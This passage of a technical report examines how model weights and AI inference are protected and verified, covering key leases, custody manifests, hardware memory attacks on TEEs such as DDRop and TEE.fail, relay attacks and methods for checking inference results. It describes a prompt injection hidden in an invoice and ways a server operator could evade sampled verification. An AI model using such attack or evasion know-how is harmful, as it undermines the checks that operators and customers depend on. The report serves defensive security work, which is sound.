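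The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) points out that a signature is useful only to someone who trusts the signer. Microsoft adds that a signature may not show whether the machine that built the file was secure. The company recommends requiring the build system to attest as well, and following the chain of attestations back to hardware that the verifier accepts.

### Leases and offline sites

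NVIDIA's design releases the decryption key when the virtual machine starts. The provider can disable the key later, but NVIDIA's test of this checks that decryption fails at boot or start-up. A virtual machine that had already decrypted the weights might therefore keep working until its next restart.

Microsoft recommends treating key release as a renewable lease. The machine has to keep supplying fresh evidence of its state, and the lease expires when that evidence no longer matches the approved state. If the provider learned that the insurer's firmware had a serious flaw, a 24-hour lease would let it stop the model within a day. A one-hour lease would let it stop the model within an hour, but a two-hour failure of the key service would also stop the insurer's letters.

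Leases are harder to run at a site with no outside connection. Microsoft warns that such a site cannot count on live threat detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud, so it has to verify machines and enforce the rules locally. If its hardware cannot protect the assets and give acceptable evidence, the site should postpone a risky operation or recheck the machine before going ahead. NVIDIA's design lets a disconnected site store the expected GPU measurements in advance. But a stored copy will not show certificates revoked since the site last updated it, so the provider would have to decide how old a copy to accept.

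### OPAQUE's manifest for weight custody

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company and NVIDIA partner, released a proposed format for these agreements in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the approved software measurements and required hardware evidence. Both the model's builder and its custodian (the organisation that runs the key service) sign it. The insurer could read the conditions before accepting them, whereas in Anthropic's design the keyserver makes the decision. Anthropic is exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run independent keyservers, which would reduce this difference.

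As in *OpenPcc*, the virtual machine's evidence is tied to a single-use challenge and a public key. The key service encrypts the model's key with that public key, so an attacker who relays someone else's evidence cannot read the model's key. The virtual machine must then renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe the model's key.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, ran a small example for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The service released a key for the approved measurement and refused it when he changed the measurement. The example used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested only the decision logic. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the public test suite has 91 cases, also uses synthetic certificates,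 and does not check GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

Siddique acknowledges that code marking a key as wiped does not prove that the key has gone from memory, and that renewal depends on a suitable clock. The key service would also accept evidence signed with a stolen attestation key.

### Rules outside the model

None of this controls what an approved model does. Suppose the insurer let its payout model send payments, and a claimant submitted a plumber's invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay ten times the amount. The right model, running on the right machine, might still follow the instruction.

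Microsoft says a model's output should recommend actions but never authorise them. A separate program with fixed rules, which Microsoft calls a deterministic mediator, sits between the model and anything it can affect. The mediator has a list of permitted actions, limits their details and frequency, and hands over credentials only for actions it has approved. It cannot be another language model, because someone might mislead that model in the same way, and it needs its own protection and attestation.

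The insurer's mediator might allow only one payment per claim, of up to 5,000, to the account on the policy. It would block a payment of 40,000 regardless of what was on the invoice. It would still allow payment of a false claim for 4,000, because the rules limit the damage but don't check whether a permitted action is right. Microsoft therefore recommends independent approval, or some other safeguard, for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences.

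### Changing a model while it runs

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that someone with access to a data centre's infrastructure could change a model's weights remotely (reported by CNN, published by Scripps News). In one demonstration, the altered model assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, its answer to a user with chest pain was to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform but says other hardware could be vulnerable too. The attack works only if the attacker has access to particular parts of the data centre's network and certain security settings are off.

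NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. These positions are compatible because Eclypsium also says that the outcome depends on how operators configure the protections. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that checks firmware for tampering.

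The finding matters for the insurer's payout model because a signature or hash check when the model loads would not detect a later change. Microsoft's guidance warns that a privileged host may be able to make such a change unless confidential computing covers the whole path, including the GPU. The insurer therefore has reason to require evidence from both the processor and the GPU, even though it has no weights of its own to keep secret.

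## When the attacker holds the machine

Eclypsium's attack came over a data centre's network, but someone with physical custody of a server can reach the same memory more directly. Intel and AMD do not promise that their TEEs protect against an attacker who opens the machine and connects equipment to its memory, which the holder of an untrusted device can do.

The exclusion covers only some physical attacks. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues explain in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that memory encryption is meant to defeat someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but not someone who tampers with the running machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *Poster*, a conference summary of their TEE.fail research, that chip makers expect data centre operators to provide physical security, while many customers buy TEEs so that they do not have to trust the operator. Some blockchain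 networks even let anyone join with a machine at home, provided it passes attestation.

### Why encrypted memory still gives things away

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, so a protected virtual machine's data travels along wires that someone can reach by opening the case. The processor therefore encrypts the data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back. In current server TEEs this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same physical address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext.

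Suppose one memory address holds the status of a claim, either "paid" or "refused". Someone recording the encrypted traffic sees only two values there and cannot decrypt either. But if they know how one claim ended, they know which value means "paid" and can read the status of every later claim stored at that address. Secret keys can be inferred in a similar way, because signing software reads key-dependent values from memory.

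The encryption also lacks freshness. Old data still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot check whether memory holds the latest value written there. If the insurer's program lowered a payout limit from 50,000 to 5,000 but the new value never reached memory, the processor would read 50,000 and detect no fault.

Both weaknesses came with an increase in encrypted memory capacity. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for PCs did not use deterministic encryption, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and the change raised this limit to a terabyte. The older design could not have held an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update, so servers already in use will keep the weakness until they are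 replaced.

### Five attacks

Researchers disclosed four attacks on server memory between September 2025 and September 2026. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A fifth attack, on AMD's Milan processors, needed no physical access.

| Attack | Disclosed | Hardware | What it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Secrecy of the attestation key | Under $1,000 |
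| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel's attestation keys, and a signing key inside an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |
| Milan root secret | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys | None beyond the server |
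| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Protected memory and start-up measurements on TDX, with a more limited effect on AMD | $159 in parts |

The cost of the equipment used to be a defence. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put it at about $170,000, which would have limited the attack to well-funded laboratories, but they built their equipment from second-hand parts. The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, gives under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, suggests that an attacker might reach a server through maintenance staff or government surveillance.

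DDRop overcomes two limits of earlier attacks on DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), those attacks could only read memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down to do so, which made them easier to notice. DDRop changes what the processor reads, at full speed. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain that the attacker needs one short visit to install the board and does everything else in software. Their $159 figure covers parts at a production run of ten, but not development or assembly.

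### What a stolen key lets its holder claim

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted an individual Intel processor's key, which sits between the attestation key and Intel's root in the certificate chain. With it they could certify attestation keys they had made themselves. The processor had all of Intel's security updates, so a verifier would have given it the best available status, "UpToDate".

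The holder of such a key can put any value in any field of a TDX report. They can set MRTD and the RTMR registers to the hashes of the insurer's approved software and model, and mark debugging as off. The nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker receives it before signing and can include it in the forged report. The Ritual employee's post describes a forged report that passed as "UpToDate" even though its measurements were nonsense.

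An attacker who can forge an attestation report doesn't need to run a TEE. If the insurer accepted a forged report, it would encrypt the burst-pipe summary with a key the attacker held, and the payout estimate could come from any program the attacker chose. A provider that released its weights based on attestation would also send the attacker the key to decrypt them.

If an attacker can forge the processor's evidence, the GPU's evidence is no longer enough either. Only the TDX measurements tie a GPU to the insurer's virtual machine, so without trustworthy measurements, a genuine GPU report proves only that such a GPU exists. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

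The damage can also spread beyond the opened machine. Secret, a blockchain network, gave the same master key to every computer that validated its transactions, so Chuang and colleagues could get the key by attacking one of them. A model provider that encrypted its weights with one key for all customers would run the same risk.

DDRop produces false evidence without a stolen key. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine, overwrote its launch measurement with that of a trusted program, and got a valid report from Intel's firmware. Revoking stolen keys would not prevent this, because the processor's key never left the processor.

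### The Milan secret

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to attack AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attacker administers the server and can change its firmware. AMD's threat model includes such an attacker, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attack.

AMD had made the attestation key depend on the firmware's version, so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger reports about newer firmware. Each chip has a root secret, and it hashes this secret repeatedly. Leaving out some details, firmware with version number v gets

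seed(v) = H(H(…H(root secret)…)), with H applied 255 − v times

Version 10 can compute the seed for version 9 by hashing its own seed. To get the seed for version 11, it would have to reverse the hash, which nobody knows how to do. The scheme depends on the root secret staying hidden, since anyone who has it can compute the seed for every version.

Shen and Qin ran an old, flawed version of the firmware on a Milan chip and used it to extract the root secret. They could then sign valid reports for any firmware version. An insurer that insisted on the latest firmware would accept such a report from a server running something else. Updating the server does not undo the theft, because the root secret is part of the chip.

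AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021, and states that the attack does not work on firmware released since. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the second step, the extraction, because an attacker has to complete the first step before it. This is reassuring only if customers can be sure that nobody has put old firmware on a server, and their evidence for that is the attestation report, which the attack forges. The insurer's safest course is to have its verifier refuse Milan processors.

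Other software-only attacks on AMD have followed the same pattern but were less permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how the attack let a malicious host read protected memory and forge reports, and mentions that AMD's advisory lists firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack with similar results. An insurer can respond to such flaws by requiring the newest firmware, as long as the root secret is safe.

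### The chip makers' replies

Intel answered WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a paper it published in 2021, which stated that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the public database of flaws. It kept the same position when *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the attacks to newer processors.

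AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it will not release mitigations because the attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel and AMD both acknowledged the DDRop findings and again pointed to their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

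AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access. Despite the exclusion, AMD released firmware against it as an extra layer of defence. AMD's response seems to depend on whether an update can fix the problem.

Intel's newer server processors have an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode stops DDRop from reading or altering other customers' virtual machines, but that an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. The insurer should want its GPU company to turn the mode on, but should not treat it as a reason to believe a report from an unknown machine.

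The chip makers are right that they never promised to withstand these attacks. Customers therefore also need to know who has the machine, which attestation does not cover. Intel advises relying parties to understand how a platform is physically protected, and notes that owners can show which platforms are theirs.

### Evidence of who keeps the machine

Most of the proposals add a signature by the organisation that keeps the server to the chipmaker's signature. AMD's version for cloud providers is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). *TEE Anchor* explains that a cloud provider registered with AMD can have its machines sign their reports with a key that AMD certifies for that provider, instead of the chip's own key, so a customer can tell which provider a report came from. VLEK works only on SEV-SNP, and AMD's documents do not appear to open it to other organisations, so a small GPU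 company might not qualify. Shen and Qin add that the chip receives its VLEK through a channel protected by the chip's own key. On Milan, a stolen root secret may therefore endanger the VLEK too.

Any owner can use Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an Intel draft submitted to the IETF in July, define an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks the platform identifier in the endorsement against the one in the attestation evidence. The signer need not be the owner, so the insurer has to decide in advance whose signature it accepts. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Endorsements expire instead, by default after five years in Intel's tool, and a server could change owners several times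 in that period. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods and, when a machine is sold, a factory reset that gives it a new identifier. Intel has published open-source programs for making and checking endorsements.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design in *Proof of Cloud*, uses a second piece of hardware, the server's TPM, which keeps its own measurements of the start-up. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. Rezabek and colleagues have the verifier check both the TDX report and the TPM's report, and compare the measurements they should share. If these match, the protected virtual machine should be on the provider's hardware. They prove this mathematically for a model in which the server's own software is malicious, and built a prototype on Google Cloud. The design relies on the cloud provider not to tamper with its own machines, on the reasoning that the damage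 to its reputation would outweigh any gain.

A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members send people to look at the hardware. This provides evidence that does not come from the operator, but Ritual's employee objects in the post that visiting every processor does not scale.

### The relay attack

All of these designs have to defeat an attack that combines genuine evidence from two machines. Suppose the GPU company publishes a certificate for each of its servers. An attacker buys a TDX server, runs the insurer's approved program on it at home, and sends the insurer a genuine report from that server with a certificate copied from the GPU company's website. Both pass their separate checks. If nothing ties them to the same machine, the insurer concludes that the program is running in the company's data centre, while the attacker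 reads the claims from the home server's memory.

*TEE Anchor*, a design from the Japanese company Acompany, prevents this with the Chip ID, a number unique to each processor that the chip maker's signed evidence already contains. The GPU company registers a server as follows:

1. An administrator takes the Intel certificate that comes with the server's attestation evidence and checks it against Intel's root key.
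2. The administrator reads the Chip ID from that certificate.
3. The company puts the Chip ID and the type of TEE into a certificate of its own, and signs it with a key that its own root key certifies.
4. The company gives the resulting certificate chain to its customers.

The insurer's verifier then adds a few steps to ordinary attestation:

1. It checks the report and Intel's certificates as usual, and stops if anything fails.
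2. It reads the Chip ID from the evidence it has just verified.
3. It checks the GPU company's certificate against the company's root key and, if it wishes, against a list of revoked certificates.
4. It compares the two Chip IDs and the two TEE types, and accepts the server only if both match.

The home server has its own Chip ID, so the copied certificate does not match and the insurer sends nothing. A stolen attestation key does not help the attacker unless it came from a registered server, because Intel's certificate links the key to its processor. The comparison also stops the diversion attack when the attacker's machine is outside the company's fleet. If the company sells a server or suspects a theft, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel.

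*TEE Anchor* also claims to protect against the relay attack on attested TLS, in which an attacker uses a genuine server's stolen private key. That claim assumes the key can leak only through a physical attack. But an ordinary bug in the server's code could also leak the key, according to Sardar's analysis of the flaw, and a custody certificate would not prevent that.

### What the extra check costs

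*TEE Anchor*'s check added about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36%, to verification on a TDX server. On an SGX server that used Microsoft's verification service, it added about 5.5 milliseconds, an increase of only 4.5% because the call to Microsoft took most of the time. Registering a server took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. The author had to use an emulator for Arm's CCA.

The paper contrasts these figures with those for DCEA, whose TPM needs about 550 milliseconds to sign a report, or 300 if it is a virtual TPM. The comparison slightly overstates *TEE Anchor*'s advantage, because its 5 milliseconds cover checking evidence that has already arrived, while the TPM figures cover producing evidence.

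The difference in speed is unimportant for the insurer. At about 50 attestations a day, the rate in the *OpenPcc* example, *TEE Anchor* would add roughly a quarter of a second to the day's work and a physical TPM about 28 seconds. A stronger argument against the TPM is that it has weaknesses of its own, and *TEE Anchor* cites an earlier attack on TPMs that needed no physical access. The argument for the TPM is that DCEA also compares the start-up measurements of the two reports, whereas a Chip ID identifies only the processor.

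### The insurer's three machines

At the rented-server stage, evidence of custody lets the insurer reject a server in an attacker's home. It would also expose a GPU company that quietly passed work to a cheaper subcontractor, unless the company signed certificates for the subcontractor's machines too. In that case, the insurer would at least have a false statement signed by the company to use in a dispute.

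The insurer still has to trust the company's guards, technicians and hiring. *TEE Anchor* puts this outside its scope, along with tampering before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors among the people who could install their board, and the server they opened would be correctly registered. The Milan attack also gets past the certificates, because an engineer with administrator rights who extracted a registered chip's root secret could sign reports for that Chip ID, and the certificate would match.

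Ritual's employee adds governments to the list. A US national security letter demands records and can forbid the recipient to mention it, and the employee puts the number of these letters in 2023 at more than 11,000. A demand for records is very different from an order to tamper with a server, though, and the employee concedes that part of the post's argument about compelled access is speculative.

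One reader of the post asked whether its advice meant that TEEs do not work and customers should just trust the big clouds. The objection has some force, since the insurer bought a TEE to avoid trusting the operator and now has to accept the operator's word about the building's physical security. But the TEE still reduces how much the insurer has to trust the operator, because an engineer with the right password can no longer read the claims from a desk. Someone would have to go to the rack or find a flaw like the one in Milan.

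Many companies could not supply this evidence today. The post reports that Microsoft's Azure includes a signature showing that a machine is in Azure, and that Google Cloud had no such signature for TDX or SEV-SNP, though it was reportedly working on one. The European host OVH and similar firms had none. Without an owner's signature, a report from such a firm's server looks the same as one from an attacker's own machine. The insurer could certify the servers itself, because *TEE Anchor* lets any organisation issue certificates. It could inspect the GPU company's servers once, record their Chip IDs and refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar list of approved processors as the stricter defence.

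None of this helps with the laptop. A custody certificate could truthfully name the insurer as its owner while the machine sat on an employee's kitchen table. In a guarded data centre the owner also has custody, but that stops being true once someone takes the machine home. De Meulemeester and colleagues tell owners of everyday laptops and phones that they need not worry about DDRop, because it targets server TEEs. That is good advice for people protecting their own data, but the insurer is worried about the employee, who does not need an interposer because an administrator can already change the laptop's software. Phones have protected keys, but those can also leak. For work done on these devices, the insurer has to rely on checks of the summary itself that need no trusted hardware.

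If the provider of the letter-writing model installed it in the insurer's data centre, the insurer would sign the custody certificates, even though it would now be the party the provider feared. A truthful certificate would confirm only that the weights were held by a party that could break into the server for the price of DDRop's parts. The provider would need an outside inspector, tamper-evident equipment, or a contract it was prepared to rely on.

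### The signatures underneath

Attestation already depends on digital signatures, and custody evidence adds another. Shen and Qin describe AMD's attestation keys as ECDSA keys, which belong to a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and Bronk and colleagues specify ECDSA for Intel's ownership endorsements. Anyone who could forge these signatures could produce a valid report for any chip, and a matching certificate from its owner, without touching a machine.

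A large enough quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures by working out the secret key from the public one. The US post-quantum standards include signature schemes designed to withstand such a computer. The insurer can reasonably ask Intel, AMD and NVIDIA when their chips will sign evidence with those schemes, and whether the servers it already rents will be able to.

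## Checking the computation itself

An attacker who opens a server or steals an attestation key can make evidence about the machine unreliable, but cannot change what the approved model should have produced. An insurer that can compute that output itself can check an answer without trusting the hardware that produced it. It can rerun the laptop model and the payout model because it has their weights, but it needs evidence from the provider for the letter-writing model, whose weights it does not have.

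### Re-running a sample

Re-running all 10,000 claims would double the work, but a sample often suffices. Suppose someone alters a share s of the runs and the insurer picks k runs at random. Each pick lands on an honest run with probability 1 − s, so all k do with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching at least one altered run is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

If someone alters 1% of the runs and the insurer re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one altered run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of claims hardly matters, so an insurer with a million claims a day would also need to re-run about 300.

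Rare alterations are much harder to catch. If someone alters 10 claims a day, 300 re-runs a day have a 26% chance of catching at least one on a given day and a 95% chance over ten days. A single altered claim has only a 3% chance of being re-run. The insurer could re-run every claim with a payout above some amount and sample the rest, since one large false payout may cost more than a hundred small ones.

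The sample has to stay secret until the server has returned its results. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a server that can predict which results will be checked can cheat on the others. The insurer should therefore draw the sample of claim numbers on its own machine, and only after it has the day's estimates.

Rerunning a sample of payout estimates takes little computing time if the insurer has somewhere to run the model. At the speed in the *OpenPcc* tests, one GPU would take about seven minutes to rerun 300 estimates of 128 tokens each. The insurer also needs each run's exact input, settings and seed, the number used to start the random choices in text generation.

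### Why honest runs differ

The same model often gives slightly different answers to the same prompt, even with the same seed. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, trace this to several layers of hardware and software. One cause is rounding, which also caused problems for Freivalds' test and makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how the server groups its requests. Results can also vary between GPU generations, drivers and mathematical libraries.

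Alves and colleagues measured differences of about one part in ten million between two generations of NVIDIA GPU in the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens have almost the same score, a difference this small can change which one the model chooses. The model then continues from that different token, so the rest of the text may change as well. An insurer that compared summaries letter by letter would therefore accuse honest employees.

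### Fingerprints with a tolerance

A checker can verify an answer without generating it again. It feeds the model the prompt and the answer it received, then compares the model's internal numbers with a fingerprint the server recorded during the original run, allowing for small differences. This is fast because a GPU can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, summarises three such methods:

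- TOPLOC records the largest values in the model's final internal state and packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.
- DiFR compares either a compressed form of the internal numbers or the tokens that a shared seed should have produced. It separated runs with weights cut to 4 bits from honest ones with an AUC above 0.999. This means that in a random pair of one honest run and one altered run, the altered one looked more suspicious at least 99.9% of the time.
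- SVIP trains a small extra model to recognise the right model's internal numbers. It misses under 5% of substitutions and wrongly flags under 3% of honest runs.

A 3% false-alarm rate is high for an insurer that re-runs 300 claims a day. If 1% of runs were altered, the sample would contain about 3 altered runs and up to 9 false alarms, so only one alarm in four would be real. The insurer would have to investigate each alarm before accusing anyone.

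With TOPLOC, the checker needs the model's weights, the full prompt, the answer and a large GPU. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) measured 71 gigabytes of GPU memory for a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The check took 81 milliseconds, compared with 10.2 seconds to generate the answer. It reveals nothing new to the insurer, which already has the claims and the weights.

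A fingerprint of the model's internal numbers does not show that the model chose the words. A dishonest employee could rewrite a summary, run the rewritten text through the approved model and send the resulting fingerprint. It would match, because the approved model did process that text.

With a shared random seed, the checker can usually work out which word the model should have produced. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 62% and "refer" 38%, and the seed produces the random number 0.30. Numbers below 0.62 mean "approve", so the next word should be "approve". Rounding might move the boundary to 0.6201, but that changes the word only if the random number falls between 0.62 and 0.6201. A substituted word will usually be too far from any boundary for rounding to explain it.

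Baser and colleagues also designed attacks that change the answer but leave the largest final values almost unchanged. TOPLOC's detection accuracy was 82.59% on their set of attacks. It was nearly perfect on the attacks from TOPLOC's original tests, such as a hidden instruction to praise tacos, so a detection rate depends heavily on who chose the attacks.

### Making runs repeatable

Alves and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by making every run bit-for-bit identical. Their system, EigenAI, fixes the GPU model, driver and software version, and records the seed. It also replaces some of the GPU's standard routines with its own, which always add numbers in the same order. The checker then only has to compare two hashes.

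In 10,000 runs of a 1,000-prompt test on two servers with H100 GPUs, every hash matched. The custom matrix routines ran at 95–98% of the usual speed. No hashes matched between an H100 and the older A100, so the checker needs the same type of GPU as the server. Faulty memory could also cause mismatches, so the researchers turned on error correction.

The insurer could ask its GPU company to run the payout model this way, and could keep one GPU of the same type, or rent one elsewhere, for re-runs. Checking laptops is harder. An insurer that issues identical laptops could keep one in its office for re-runs, but the tests covered only data-centre GPUs.

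EigenAI also penalises cheating. The operator signs a receipt for each run and puts down a deposit in cryptocurrency. For a limited time, anyone can demand a re-run, which a committee carries out inside TEEs. If two-thirds of the committee do not confirm the result, the operator loses deposit money. Let G be the gain from a faked run, S the deposit lost and π the chance of a check. Cheating then loses money on average if

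(1 − π)G − πS < 0

which is the same as π > G/(G + S). If a fake estimate saves the GPU company one cent and the deposit is €100, checking one run in 10,000 is enough.

The calculation changes if someone wants to alter a payout. If a false payout is worth €5,000 and the chance of a check is 3%, the deposit would have to exceed €161,000 to deter fraud. It would also have to belong to the person who gains, because if a dishonest engineer shares the money with a claimant, the deposit lost is the company's.

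### Two servers and a referee

The insurer can avoid re-running anything large if it sends the same claim to two GPU companies and at least one is honest. If the answers agree, it accepts them. If they differ, it acts as referee and finds the first step where the two runs diverged.

Both companies keep a hash of the model's state after every step. Suppose an estimate has 128 tokens and the model has 32 layers, which makes 4,096 steps. The insurer asks both for the hash after step 2,048. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. Each question halves the range, so after 12 questions one step remains. The insurer computes that step itself, using the weights of a single layer, and sees which company was wrong.

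*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) includes a protocol of this kind for two servers. Verde allows more servers and also requires at least one to be honest. Honest servers' results must match to the last bit, or the search will end at a harmless rounding difference. According to Song, Verde's software for repeatable arithmetic slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58–98%. That is a much larger slowdown than EigenAI's, although the two systems use different software.

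The insurer pays for every run twice, and the check fails if both companies cheat in the same way. This could happen without conspiracy if both quietly bought capacity from the same subcontractor.

### Checking without a GPU

A server can also commit to its internal numbers and let the insurer test a few of them later, usually with a Merkle tree. The server hashes each piece of data, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash is left. To reveal one piece, it sends that piece and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. Revealing one piece out of a million takes 20 such hashes, and a changed piece would give a different root.

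TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues, uses polynomials for the same purpose. Suppose the server wants to commit to the numbers 3 and 5. The line f(X) = 2X + 1 takes those values at X = 1 and X = 2. To prove that the second number is 5, the server divides f(X) − 5 by X − 2 and gets 2 with no remainder. If it claimed 6, it would have to divide 2X − 5 by X − 2, which leaves a remainder. The insurer tests the division at one point that nobody knows, encoded in public parameters. Real data need polynomials of much higher degree, so Baser and colleagues arrange the numbers in a grid and use several variables. This cut the time to fit a polynomial to 4,096 values from 4.1 seconds to 0.125.

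After the server commits to the run, the insurer picks some layers, asks for entries from them and recomputes those entries from the weights. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, committing and proving took the server 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of the time taken to answer. The insurer's check took 12 milliseconds and needed no GPU. Detection accuracy was 96.02% on the attacks that TOPLOC caught 82.59% of the time.

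It makes sense to first check the layers that affect the answer most, but a server operator who knows this can alter the others freely. When the insurer always checked the most influential layers, 3.98% of attacks changed the answer and escaped detection, compared with 10.62% when it chose layers at random. Random choice left fewer attacks undetected overall, but more of those changed the answer. The public parameters also have to come from an honest setup, because anyone who kept the secret point could fake the proofs.

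Anchuri and colleagues use Merkle trees and a simpler test. The value of each neuron, a_j, should follow from the neurons that feed it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where the w_ij are weights and φ is a simple non-linear function. The insurer picks a random neuron in the output and checks this equation. It then picks one of the neurons that feed it, and continues back to the input. Checking isolated neurons worked badly, because the differences between a true and a false run usually appear only in the late layers. A path always crosses those layers and ends at an input that the insurer knows.

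Proving takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the path test caught every model that behaved very differently from the right one. It also withstood several attempts to forge a run. The formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a model that behaves very differently, so it would not cover a GPU company altering one payout.

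For the path test, the insurer needs only a commitment to the weights, not a copy of them, and the server reveals the weights along each path. Revealing them is harmless for the payout model, whose weights are public. The provider of the letter-writing model would object, since each check would reveal a little more of its model.

### Sampling inside the provider's TEE

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for models whose weights must stay secret. It covers both fine-tuning and inference, but only inference matters for the insurer's letters. The provider publishes a hash of the model in advance. As the model writes a letter, the provider records the numbers that pass between blocks of layers and sends the insurer their hashes. Later, the insurer picks a block to check. A TEE on the provider's premises loads that block's weights and recorded input and checks them against the hashes. It then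 recomputes the output, compares it with the recorded one, and reveals only whether the checks passed.

Recording adds little overhead. It made inference take 7–15% longer with Qwen3-14B and 4–14% longer with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it used 0.8–3.8 megabytes of storage per request. Each check took 6–27 seconds. At 27 seconds, 300 checks a day would take a little over two hours, and several TEEs could share the work.

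The number of blocks affects the sampling formula. The Llama model has 32 layers, or eight blocks of four. If the provider altered one block in 1% of letters, and the insurer checked one random block in each of 300 letters, the insurer would have a 31% chance of catching it, compared with 95% if it checked all eight blocks in each letter. Replacing the whole model would alter every block, so checking one block per letter is enough to detect it.

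Low-precision arithmetic weakens the comparison. Many services store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Jin and colleagues found that its rounding errors were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller. They therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum, which doubles the memory for a provider that now uses 16. They add that such an attack takes time to compute while a customer waits for the reply, but they do not treat this as a guarantee against it.

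Like AFTUNE, Song's method loses detail when it checks less often, though the two used different tolerances. In his tests with weights cut to 8 bits, the results fell outside the tolerance for 68.1% of the computation when he checked every matrix multiplication, but for only 3.3% when he checked once per layer.

AFTUNE still depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the provider being audited has physical custody of that hardware. A provider willing to open its own server could forge the TEE's result.

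### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here it would show that the model with this published commitment produced this letter from this claim. The provider keeps its weights private, and the insurer needs neither a GPU nor a TEE.

To build the proof, the provider turns every step of the computation into equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. This takes far more computation than running the model. Baser and colleagues report that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes 803 seconds to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and about four seconds to check it. According to Jin and colleagues, proving a single token takes about that long. Even if 803 seconds were enough for a whole letter, proving 10,000 letters a day would keep 93 GPUs busy around the clock.

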